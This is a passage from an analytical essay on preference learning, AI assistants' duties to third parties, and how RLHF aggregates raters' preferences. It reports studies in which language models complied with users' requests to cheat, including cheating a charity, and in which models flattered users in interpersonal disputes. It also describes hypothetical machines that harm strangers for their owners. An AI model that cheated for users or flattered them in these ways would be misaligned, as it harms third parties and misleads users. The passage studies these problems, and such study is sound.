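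It seems safe to assume that people generally pursue what they want, but more specific assumptions are riskier. Li cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants made choices that didn't fit standard models of rational preference.

### Watching people in different company

If we do assume people are fairly good at getting what they want, a machine can learn about their motives by watching what they do when other people have more or less to lose. Suppose Ann finds a second wallet after taking the first. It is also worth 5 to her, but its owner would lose 20. If she leaves it alone, the probability that she cares about the owners rises from 0.29 to 0.91.

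Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, develop this idea for groups. In their model, each agent values its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others in its group, so λ works like the coefficients in Russell's model. They prove that an observer can work out each agent's λ exactly by watching that agent in two groups, as long as the groups create different enough situations. The proof assumes that the agents know each other's rewards, that they follow a version of the exponential choice rule, and that each agent cares equally about everyone it meets.

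They tested several methods on simulated three-player games, with the players drawn from a pool of four. Random guessing would be expected to give an error of 1. Their main method estimated λ with an error of 0.024 when it used all four possible groups and 0.352 when it used only one. Another of their methods depended less on seeing different groups, with an error of 0.040 for all four and 0.059 for one. Two older methods, which used a single group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313, so one did much worse than guessing.

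Their other experiment simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom worked each shift. One chef got rewards for cooking, one for delivering meals and one for both. The chefs were slightly hostile, with values of λ between −0.25 and 0, and could block each other's access to the cooking pot. After inferring the chefs' rewards, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner, which they could set to care about the remaining chef to any degree.

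When the main method had observed all three pairs of chefs, the remaining chef did almost as well as with a partner that knew the true rewards. The error was 0.025, compared with 0.330 when the method had observed only one pair. With one of the older methods, the error was 0.450, and making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and in some cases made him worse off.

If a chef blocks the pot to annoy his colleague, a machine might infer that he likes standing there and try to help him do it. A rule that ignores hostile preferences can't prevent this kind of mistake, because the machine must first recognise which preferences are hostile.

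The simulations also leave out some of what makes real hostility difficult. People usually hate particular neighbours or groups rather than everyone. And λ is only an overall coefficient, so it couldn't show that the woman who cares about Bob also envies him.

Language models might have an advantage here because they learn from text in which people constantly explain each other's motives, so they may pick up some of the assumptions that people share. But the evidence on how well they learn preferences from choices is mixed. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?* (2024), a language model saw a decision maker's past choices about risk and then made recommendations on new problems. It learned the preferences reliably in some ranges of cases and persistently failed in others. The experiment didn't test whether a model could work out how much someone cares about other people.

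*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates language models' own social preferences from their answers to direct questions, then compares those estimates with the models' choices in games. In every game, all the models earned more for themselves than their answers predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in a public goods game, where players choose how much to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. Their answers implied a fairly balanced division, but in the game they did well for themselves and left their partners with little. Li describes a similar gap between what people say they prefer and what they do. An observer who treats either the answers or the choices as the real preferences makes another assumption.

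### Learning a want and adopting it

Suppose the machine has correctly inferred that Ann wants the money and doesn't care about the owner. What it does with this information depends on its own goal.

Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that recommends videos with the sole goal of getting users to watch them to the end. The videos differ in how well they fit a user's preferences and how well they exploit the user's weaknesses, for instance with cliffhangers. A system with complete information about its users got them to finish about 77% of the videos, but on average left them 2.4 units worse off than if they had done something else with their time. Another system, which chose the video each user would prefer, got them to finish only 46% but left them about 3 units better off. Both systems had information about the users' preferences, but only the second had the goal of satisfying them.

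A machine can learn what people want without adopting it, but some machines do adopt what they learn. Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) used inverse reinforcement learning in *Culturally-attuned AI* to teach AI agents how altruistic to be. They recruited 300 people in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a cooking game. Each player had a minute to cook as many onion soups as possible. A second player, secretly a computer program, had to walk much further for onions and called for help. Giving it an onion took time and so lowered the human player's score.

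In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues then inferred a reward function from each group's play and used it to control an AI agent. They report that the agents reproduced their group's average level of altruism, including in situations they hadn't been trained on. Participants within each group varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.28 and 0.21, much larger than the difference between the group averages.

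Oliveira and colleagues compare their agents to children who absorb the values of the culture they grow up in. But children who grow up among thieves may learn to steal. The researchers also trained one agent on play in which nobody shared onions, and as expected it valued sharing very little. Machines of this kind adopt the reward function they infer, so the science-fiction writer's worry about them is reasonable.

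Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks whether the data for such a machine should include everyone's behaviour or leave out people who are clearly unethical. Leaving out thieves might stop the machine from copying them, but would also make it worse at predicting theft. If the designers used the law to decide who was unethical, they might leave out the starving hiker's hunger, or an enslaved woman's wish to escape. It seems better to let the machine learn from everyone and to decide separately which preferences it should serve.

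Gabriel has several objections to serving revealed preferences, the ones people show by their behaviour. Two of them are about evidence. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and people's ordinary choices say little about what they would want in a rare emergency. His other objections would apply even if the machine inferred everything correctly:

- People sometimes want things that harm them, because of ignorance or addiction, or because they want to hurt themselves.
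- They have preferences about how others should live, and some want others to suffer.
- People who have had few opportunities may learn to want very little, so a machine that gave them only what they wanted would help to keep things unfair.

Gabriel concludes that nobody can make an AI ethical just by having it learn from people's choices, because what people do doesn't determine what anyone ought to do. He doesn't think serving a person's interests would be enough either. Stealing may be in my interest, but that doesn't entitle me to steal.

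A preference utilitarian has a partial answer to this. Her view counts everyone's preferences, including those of the wallet's owner, and not only those of the person the machine is watching. This helps with theft, but not with the third objection in the list. If the victims of an unfair society have learned to want little, counting their preferences will still give them little.

Russell's principles are open to the same objections. According to *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, he said in his Reith lectures for the BBC that an AI that learned from human preferences would not turn out evil. The difference between learning a preference and adopting it supports part of his claim, since a machine built on his principles would have no use for Ann's wallet and would care about the owner's preferences as well as hers. But the science-fiction writer objects that the principles don't deal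 with evil, because they require the machine to satisfy human preferences, which include a sadist's. He adds that if laws and morality have to limit what the machine learns from people, behaviour isn't the "ultimate" source of information.

Russell could reply that behaviour is still the ultimate source of information about what people prefer, and that laws and morality matter for deciding which of those preferences to serve. This reply would defend his third principle, as long as the machine also had some normative assumptions. But he would be conceding that his first principle is incomplete. He seems to accept this, since he lists "the preferences of evil individuals" among the unsolved problems for machines whose actions affect more than one person.

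His suggestion of setting negative coefficients to zero would supply part of what is missing. But a machine couldn't learn this rule by watching people, because it is about which preferences ought to count. Even with the rule, the machine would still count the full 5 units that an indifferent Ann gains from taking the wallet.

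## Acting for one user when other people bear the cost

The machine that counted Ann's gain from the wallet also counted the owner's loss. Most AI assistants have the narrower job of helping whoever is using them. If Ann asks an assistant to help her get the wallet, the owner isn't part of the conversation, and nobody has told the assistant what he wants.

### Alignment with the operator and with society

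Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two senses in which an AI system can be aligned. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the person or firm running it, regardless of the effect on anyone else. An assistant that helps Ann steal because she wants to could have perfect direct alignment. A system has social alignment if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

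In one of their examples, Mark develops a system to recommend posts on a social network and sets it to maximise users' engagement. It succeeds, but it also makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on regardless, direct alignment has succeeded and social alignment has failed. The system does the same thing in both cases, and only Mark's preferences differ.

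Externalities make up the gap between the two kinds of alignment. For Korinek and Balwit, an AI system creates an externality when it affects people without their consent and the beneficiary doesn't compensate them. A system with only direct alignment avoids such effects to the extent that its operator cares about them. In the linear model, Ann's assistant gives the wallet owner's well-being the same weight, c, that Ann does. If she were a perfect altruist, the gap would close. But Korinek and Balwit warn that a supposed altruist who misjudges what other people want becomes a dictator.

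Korinek and Balwit don't think a system should avoid every externality. A system that creates a lot of value may be worth having even if some people lose their jobs. It should strike the balance that society would choose, but on many questions people disagree about what that is. They therefore use a weaker standard, under which a system is socially aligned if it never contradicts the rankings people generally agree on. This rules out a lot, such as active discrimination against minorities, but it probably doesn't determine how hard an assistant may bargain for its user.

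### The loyal machine and the impartial one

In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes what could go wrong at either extreme. In one example, a robot's owner has arranged dinner with the UN Secretary-General on the evening of her wedding anniversary. The robot frees her evening by delaying the Secretary-General's plane.

This machine acts for its owner and gives other people's well-being only as much weight as she does. If her coefficient on a stranger's well-being is 0.1, the machine will lower his well-being by up to 10 units to raise hers by 1. People who care that little about strangers usually don't harm them much, because they have few opportunities and would be embarrassed if anyone found out. A capable machine would have far more opportunities, and its owner might never learn what it did for her.

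An impartial machine, by contrast, may neglect its owner. For example, the owner comes home hungry and asks for dinner, but the robot leaves because people in another country need its help more. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. Leaving may do the most good, but few people would buy a robot that did this, and it can't help anyone if it isn't sold.

One possible compromise is to give the owner's preferences extra weight. Suppose that having the robot cook dinner is worth 1 unit to her, and that the robot could do 100 units of good abroad in the same time. It will stay and cook only if her preferences have more than 100 times the weight of a stranger's. But with that weight, it would also do 100 units of harm to a stranger to gain her 1 unit. If her preferences had only twice the weight, strangers would be much safer, but the robot would go abroad instead of cooking her dinner.

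Most people want the robot to make dinner and leave strangers alone, but no single weight gives that result. To get it, the robot has to treat harming people differently from failing to help them. A sum of preferences can't do this, because it counts a loss of 100 the same as a missed gain of 100.

### Three designs and four requests

Developers could still choose the impartial design, in which an assistant weighs everyone's preferences equally. They could have it serve its user unless this would harm others, which amounts to a harm principle. Or they could have it do for its user what a human agent may do for a client under the law and the duties of the role.

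Suppose Ann has $20,000 in savings and asks for help with four things:

- stealing $500 from a woman with $2 million, who will never notice;
- buying a used car from a man with $2,000, who will accept $6,000, when she would pay up to $8,000;
- persuading a café to buy its bread from her bakery instead of Ben's;
- writing a message that will hurt a former friend as much as possible.

| Request | Weigh everyone's preferences | Serve the user but harm nobody | Follow the law and the role |
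|---|---|---|---|
| Steal $500 | Help, if it stays secret | Refuse | Refuse |
| Bargain for the car | Pay $8,000 | Help, without lies or threats | Help, without fraud |
| Win the café | Depends on how much Ben needs it | Refuse, if every loss is a harm | Help |
| Write the cruel message | Usually refuse | Refuse | Usually help |

An assistant that weighs everyone's preferences has the same reason to help with the theft as the secret thief had to commit it, since $500 matters about a hundred times as much to Ann as to the victim. Ann would also do better to bargain for herself than to let this assistant negotiate for her. If we count only the money, every extra dollar on the price of the car raises total utility until the price reaches $9,000, because the seller is so much poorer than Ann. The assistant should therefore pay $8,000, the most that Ann will accept, and it has no reason to hide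 her limit from the seller. This is the Somalia problem on a small scale.

The law and the duties of an agent give a sensible answer about the car. The assistant takes Ann's side, and the seller can look after himself or use an assistant of his own. They give less guidance about the message. A single vicious message often breaks no law, and it isn't obvious whether the assistant's role is that of a secretary, who might type the message, or a good friend, who would try to talk Ann out of it. The law can also be wrong. An assistant that followed American law in 1850 would have refused to help the farmer who hid an escaped woman in his barn.

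A harm principle handles the theft and the message well, but it seems to forbid Ann from competing with Ben.

### Which harms are wrongful

Suppose the café brings Ben $1,000 a month. If Ann wins the café's business, he loses as much as if a burglar took $1,000 from his till every month. An assistant that refused to cause anyone a loss couldn't help Ann's bakery or help her apply for a job that somebody else wants.

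John Stuart Mill, who made the harm principle famous in *On Liberty* (1859), saw this difficulty. He observed that anyone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment. He thought society should interfere with such success only if it came from fraud, treachery or force. Korinek and Balwit take a similar view of two corporations whose AI systems compete fiercely. They call each system socially aligned, even though it imposes large externalities on the other firm, because society's norms permit competition that benefits consumers and stays within the law.

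So a workable harm principle forbids only wrongful harm, and we can't tell which harms are wrongful from the size of the loss. The natural explanation is that Ben owns the money in his till but has no right to the café's customers. This brings back the dispute over what counts as theft, and a preference utilitarian can't simply assume an answer.

She can make more progress by comparing the effects of different rules. Letting bakeries compete leads to better and cheaper bread, while letting them burgle each other leads to more locks. On this view, a harm is wrongful if the best public rules forbid it.

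The secret thief could reply to this type of argument that his one theft wouldn't change what anybody expected. An assistant's developer can't say the same, because it chooses a policy for everyone who makes the same request, and people will find out what the policy is. Most users who describe a theft as secret and harmless will probably be wrong, like the people Hare wouldn't trust to judge such cases for themselves. The assistant can't easily pick out the exceptions, since it usually has only the users' descriptions. Rule utilitarianism therefore suits an assistant better than it suits a lone thief.

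Some harms remain hard to classify. A letter ending a relationship may hurt more than an insult, and an honest review may cost a restaurant more than a broken window. An assistant should presumably help write both. Ann's message seems different because its purpose is to cause pain, whereas the person ending a relationship would rather cause none. So the assistant also has to judge what its user intends. Ann stated her purpose, but a more cautious user might ask only for a "frank" message.

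### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version dated 27 October 2025, the company's aims include preventing its models from causing serious harm "to users or others", which explicitly covers third parties.

OpenAI reorganised the document on 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it now has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, reducing harm, honesty and transparency, respect for people's autonomy, and care. OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, but only within limits. The company sets the outer limits, developers direct their own applications within them, and users direct the model within both.

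According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the new version leaves the red lines, OpenAI's most basic prohibitions, unchanged. The "root-level" rules, which come only from OpenAI, now put more emphasis on preventing a model from breaking the law or exposing private information. But OpenAI moved another principle, that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions, from root level to user level, where a user can explicitly override it.

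This looks like a move towards loyalty to the user, because the people who suffer from a side effect have no say in whether the user overrides the principle. It may not matter much in practice, since thezvi, who dislikes the change, reports that the AI model Opus didn't consider it a functional change, given what users could already do. It also doesn't permit users to harm whomever they like, because the red lines and the root-level rules still apply.

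OpenAI also rejects the impartial design. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it warns that a model that privately decides what people "really" want, or what future society should choose, puts its own judgement in place of theirs. In the same passage, OpenAI says the model may help a user reflect on whether to send an angry email, but the decision belongs to the user. Its stated reason for reflecting is that the user might regret sending the email, and the passage doesn't mention how the recipient might feel.

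In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude models, Anthropic compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but doesn't violate the safety codes that protect other people. When Claude negotiates for a user, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests. This gives the ordinary answer about Ann's car. The contractor comparison helps less with her cruel message, because there is no safety code for messages.

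Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Delegating dishonesty

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, an article in *Nature*, tested what people ask machines to do for them and whether the machines do it. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some reported the numbers themselves, and others had a machine report for them. The first experiment had 597 participants. The second had 801 and let people choose whether to delegate. Among those who did, the results were very similar:

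| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | About 95% |
| By giving the machine an explicit rule for each number | About 75% |
| By choosing examples for the machine to learn from | About 50% |
| By setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that people avoid cheating partly because they don't want to see themselves as dishonest. Someone who can turn a dial towards profit and leave the details to the machine doesn't have to write a rule stating that a 1 should be reported as a 6.

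This complicates the idea of a machine that simply does what its user prefers. The first experiment assigned people to methods at random, so the four groups presumably cared about honesty about equally. Yet nearly everyone in one group was honest, and hardly anyone in another was. If such a machine treated the dial as a full statement of its user's preferences, it would cheat for many people who would not themselves have cheated.

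In a third experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear difference between those for humans and those for machines. When the instructions asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Köbis and colleagues also paid 975 people to act as human agents and follow their instructions, but many of them reported honestly when told to cheat.

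Cheating on the die rolls took money only from the experimenters, but in a fourth study it reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the charity. This time they asked for slightly more cheating from machines than from human agents, wanting a machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and a human agent to declare 85.0%. The machines carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating.

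So other people's consciences have been protecting third parties. Someone who needs a bookkeeper's help to cheat a charity has to find one who is willing. If a loyal machine can do the bookkeeper's job, only the user's own scruples protect the charity, and the dial shows how easily these can fail.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best. A general reminder that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity was less effective, though it would be much easier to apply to every task. This is a reason to doubt that broad values such as reducing harm will be enough without specific rules, though training a model on such values may work better than reminding it of them. Newer models have replaced the four in the study, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants.

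### Flattering advice

Ann may also harm someone without asking for help to do it. Suppose she has quarrelled with her sister and asks an assistant which of them was right. If it tells her she was, she may never apologise.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) tested 11 AI models and found that their responses endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people's responses did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had behaved badly, but the models' responses supported the poster in 51% of cases.

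Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, participants imagined they were the person in the wrong in one of four such disputes, and read a reply that either flattered them or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

| | Felt more in the right | Less willing to repair the conflict |
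|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute (804 people) | 62% | 28% |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 43% | 21% |
| Real dispute (800 people) | 25% | 10% |

The figures compare people who got flattering replies with people who got critical ones. The second experiment replicates the main result with new participants. The preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported only the other two experiments. Whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI made no significant difference.

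Participants still preferred the flattering replies. In both of the preprint's experiments, they rated them 9% higher in quality and were 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions.

In the third experiment, Cheng and colleagues instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so neither was neutral. Some of the difference may therefore come from people feeling worse after criticism rather than better after flattery, and a balanced adviser might have got better ratings than the harsh one. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised.

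*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter in *Science*, accepts that the experiments establish a causal link but says questions about method and interpretation remain. It calls flattery a predictable by-product of training on users' preferences.

### Why the absent person has no voice

Developers often train an assistant with a reward model, which learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two replies they will prefer. In a common version, the probability that a user prefers reply F to reply H is

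1 / (1 + e^−(r(F) − r(H)))

where r is the score that the reward model gives each reply. The developers adjust the scores to fit the comparisons and then train the assistant to produce replies with high scores.

Suppose Ann gets 1 unit more from a flattering reply than from an honest one, but the flattering reply leaves her sister 3 units worse off because Ann doesn't apologise. If Ann cares only about herself and users like her choose by the same exponential rule, they will prefer the flattering reply about 73% of the time, and the reward model will learn to score it 1 point higher. If the sister lost 30 units instead of 3, the comparisons would be the same, so training would produce the same assistant.

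Her sister's loss can affect the scores only if Ann cares about it. If Ann gives her sister's well-being a weight of 0.2, she still gets 1 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.4 more from the flattering reply, so she prefers it. With a weight above one third, she would prefer the honest reply, but only if she knew what her sister stood to lose. Flattery makes her less likely to know this. In an exploratory analysis for the preprint, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

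So there are two separate problems. If Ann loves her sister, she gives the wrong rating because she lacks information, and her informed preference would correct it. If she cares only a little about her sister, the rating accurately reflects what she wants, and better information wouldn't change it.

Suppose the sister asks the same assistant about the quarrel, and it also tells her that she was in the right. If neither cares about the other, each sister gains 1 from her own flattering reply and loses 3 from the other's, so both end up 2 worse off than if the assistant had been honest with both. Yet each prefers flattery in the conversation she rates. Averaging many users' ratings wouldn't solve this, because people don't rate the conversations that others have about them.

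On the day it published the new Model Spec, OpenAI also changed the GPT-6 model in ChatGPT to make its language less flattering. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the change applied to users on free or low-cost plans, but not to the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans. A plainer tone may not help the sister. Cheng and colleagues found that how right participants felt and how willing they were to make amends depended on whether the reply took their side, while the warmth of the reply had no significant effect on either.

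Developers could instead ask people outside the conversation to judge the replies, much as the Reddit community judged the disputes. These judges could consider the sister, but they would know her only from Ann's account. They would have to guess what the sister wants and decide how much that should count against what Ann wants, and they couldn't learn either from Ann's ratings.

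## Combining many people's preferences in an AI system

Developers usually train one reward model on comparisons from many people. When these people disagree, the model still gives each answer a single score, so the training procedure combines their preferences even if nobody chose a method for doing so. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that studies this procedure using social choice theory, the mathematics of turning individual preferences into a collective decision.

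### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a joke, and 100 raters compare two replies. Joke X mocks a small religious group, and joke Y mocks nobody. Seventy raters find X slightly funnier, and each would gain 1 unit of utility if the chatbot told X instead of Y. The other thirty belong to the group, and each would lose 10 units.

Since 70% of the raters chose X, the usual reward model fits their choices best when

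r(X) − r(Y) = ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85

Joke X gets the higher score, although telling it would lower total utility by 230 (a gain of 70 minus a loss of 300). The comparisons recorded which joke each rater preferred but not how strongly. The scores would be the same if each of the thirty had stood to lose 1,000.

This assumes that the raters always choose the joke they prefer. If they sometimes choose the other one, how often they do so depends partly on how strong their preferences are. Suppose they follow the exponential rule with a β of 1. The seventy then choose X only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, and the thirty almost never choose it. X gets about 51% of the votes, and its lead shrinks to 0.05. If β were below about 0.9, Y would win. But a person who would lose 10 already chooses Y nearly every time, so making her loss a hundred times larger would barely change the data.

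Training then magnifies the lead. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method, developers train the chatbot to favour high-scoring answers and penalise it for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Halpern and colleagues explain that, in the ideal case, this multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(k × score), where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the chatbot originally told the two jokes equally often and k is 5, it will now tell X about 99% of the time.

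Halpern and colleagues add that many prominent systems replace the raters' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training the reward model. The model then can't learn that thirty people objected.

### An accidental Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what ordinary preference learning does when raters differ in ways that aren't recorded in the model's data. Their example is a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' ratings. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Most users benefit slightly, but poorer students lose advice they needed to afford college.

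Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that a rater prefers an answer to another answer. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of answers equally common, and a model that can give any answer any score.

With only two answers, the Borda count favors the one the majority prefers. With more, the result can depend on which other answers the developers included. Suppose they add two clumsily worded versions of Y. Everyone prefers the original Y to both, but the thirty would rather hear either of them than X. X wins 70% of its comparisons with each version of Y, so its Borda count is 70%. Y wins 30% of its comparisons with X and all of those with the clumsy versions, so its Borda count is 77%. Y therefore scores higher than X, even though nobody has changed their mind about the two.

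This is the better outcome, but the thirty got it by luck. If the developers had instead added two clumsy versions of X, X would have won by 90% to 30%. Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies are common in this kind of data because chatbots produce many paraphrases of the same answer, and the number of copies may have little to do with what people want.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. This can protect a minority, though critics complain that it rewards blandness. The Borda count doesn't track average utility reliably, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always do so from these comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They also note that ordinary preference learning ranks answers correctly when raters' opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer.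 The joke doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about X vary far more than opinions about Y.

### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

A voting rule should at least respect unanimity. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, show that standard reward models can fail to do this. They study models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and they assume that each rater judges answers in the same way, using their own weights.

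Naming the features in their proof shows how the failure happens. Suppose answer A has 2 units of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 of each, and C has neither. Seventy per cent of raters like detail and warmth equally, so they prefer A to B and B to C. The other thirty per cent dislike detail and don't care about warmth, so they rank the answers in reverse. Every comparison splits 70 to 30, and the best fit spaces the three scores evenly. Scoring by detail alone produces that spacing, so the model learns to score answers at about 0.58 times their detail and to ignore warmth.

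We can now add near-copies of all three answers, including a version of C with slightly less detail and twice as much extra warmth. Everyone prefers this version to C. The first group likes the gain in warmth more than it minds the loss of detail, and the second group is glad to have less detail. But the model gives this version a lower score than C, because the score depends only on detail. The unanimous preference has almost no effect on the fit because the two answers are nearly identical.

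More complex models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that it can still arise when the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or the output of a simple neural network of any fixed width. They apply the result to systems trained on written principles by treating each principle as a voter. One reply could then score higher than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. They also show that training respects unanimity if the differences between the compared answers are equally large and spread evenly in all directions. These results prove that the failure is possible but don't show that it is common, and the remedy assumes data more regular than any real dataset.

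A preference theorist may have reasons to reject some unanimous preferences, such as Adam and Ben's preference for a policy that leaves them both worse off. But the raters in this example have no ill will toward anyone. They all want a slightly warmer and shorter answer, and the model goes against their preference by accident.

Ge and colleagues also find that standard training can contradict the majority even when some set of weights would agree with the majority on every pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, a 2026 paper, cites a proof by Xiao and colleagues that RLHF follows majorities when a single person labels each comparison. This shouldn't reassure a preference utilitarian, because following the majority means telling joke X. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that respects both unanimity and majorities, but it would also choose X if these were the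 only two jokes.

### How much average utility is lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 5 means that, in the worst case, people could have had five times as much utility on average. In their model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and raters choose by the exponential rule.

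They prove that if each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 5 when β is 10. To see why, suppose that about 9% of raters get a utility of 1 from answer A and nothing from the others. The remaining 91% get nothing from A and 0.02 from each of the others. A few people choose A almost every time, and many people choose against it slightly more often than not, so A wins half its comparisons. Every other answer does too. The average utility of A is about 0.09, compared with 0.018 for the rest, but the data give no clue which answer is A.

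RLHF can do worse than this minimum. If developers don't limit how far the chatbot may drift, RLHF's distortion is at least about β for large β and grows no faster than β². If they do limit it, the distortion can grow exponentially. This happens when raters mostly compare answers with a popular alternative that the chatbot is very unlikely to give. The reward model then fits those comparisons at the expense of the rare comparisons between answers the chatbot might actually give. Nash learning from human feedback avoids this problem. It looks for a mix of answers that would win at least half the votes against any other mix within the limit. The distortion of this method equals the minimum.

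*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential result to a mismatch between the answers people rated and the answers the original model tends to give. When the two match, RLHF with limits on extreme scores does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor. So disagreement among raters doesn't usually ruin RLHF by itself, and developers can reduce the loss by collecting ratings on answers the model is likely to give.

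### Measuring hostility accurately

If the developers could measure everyone's utility exactly, they would see that X lowers the total by 230 and train the chatbot to tell Y.

But suppose that forty of the seventy dislike the religious group. Each of the forty still gains 1 from the humour of X, but now also gains 10 from the distress of the thirty. This requires very little dislike. The thirty lose 300 units between them, so in the linear model a coefficient of about −0.03 on each person's well-being is enough. The total is now 70 + 400 − 300 = 170, so the developers should train the chatbot to tell X.

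The forty would have chosen X anyway, so the comparisons are unchanged and an ordinary reward model still puts X ahead by 0.85. With perfect measurement, the system would choose X because of the hostility. Measuring distortion doesn't expose this problem, because its standard, average utility, already includes the hostile gains. Better measurement helps the thirty when the others are mildly amused, but not when enough of the others want them to be hurt.

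Siththaranjan and colleagues explain that the Borda count gives too little weight to the students who need the Pell Grant, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

### Exaggerating harm and hiding hostility

People who know how a system will use their ratings may not rate honestly. When the two clumsy versions of Y helped Y win, the seventy could have prevented this by claiming to prefer both of them to Y. Y would then win only 30% of its comparisons, the better of the clumsy versions would win 67%, and X would come first with 70%.

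A system that measures how strongly people hold their preferences gives them a reason to exaggerate. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single dishonest rater can make the result of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater overstates a preference about a feature that doesn't matter to anyone.

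They also prove that if nobody can ever gain by lying, a system with k raters may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total, or 1% with 100 raters. In the worst case, such a system either lets one particular rater decide everything or only ever chooses between the same two options, whatever people say.

Their own method reduces the incentive to lie but doesn't remove it. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and then allows cautiously for errors in the estimates. Exaggeration hardly moves the median, because a rater who is already above it gains nothing by going higher. Under their assumptions, the method approaches the best result as the numbers of raters and samples grow. But a method that ignores exaggerated losses also ignores real ones if only a minority suffers them. If seventy people gain 1 and thirty lose 10, the median is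 a gain of 1, so the method would still favour joke X.

Another way to discourage lying is to pick one rater at random and do what she wants. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses this rule as its main example. A rater's answer matters only if she is picked, and in that case honesty serves her best. Under this rule, the chatbot would have a 70% chance of telling X.

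A rule against counting hostile preferences gives people a reason to conceal them. Suppose the developers ask people why they like X and leave out any pleasure in the thirty people's distress. The forty hostile raters could each claim to find the joke extremely funny and report a gain of 11 from its humour, which would return the total to 170. The rule would then exclude only the malice that people admit to, though it may still discourage people from learning to hate their neighbours.

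People could also make false accusations. The thirty might claim that all seventy are malicious, including those who merely like the joke. If the developers believed them, the system would give no weight to the seventy's enjoyment, however funny the joke was.

Developers could test raters' motives, instead of asking about them, by showing the raters the same joke about several other groups. Someone who finds only one version hilarious probably isn't responding to the wordplay. A rater who saw through the test could praise every version, but he would then be asking for jokes he doesn't enjoy, so he has less reason to lie. A rater might also prefer one version because he knows something about that group, so the test can suggest hostility but can't prove it.

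### Who decides which preferences count

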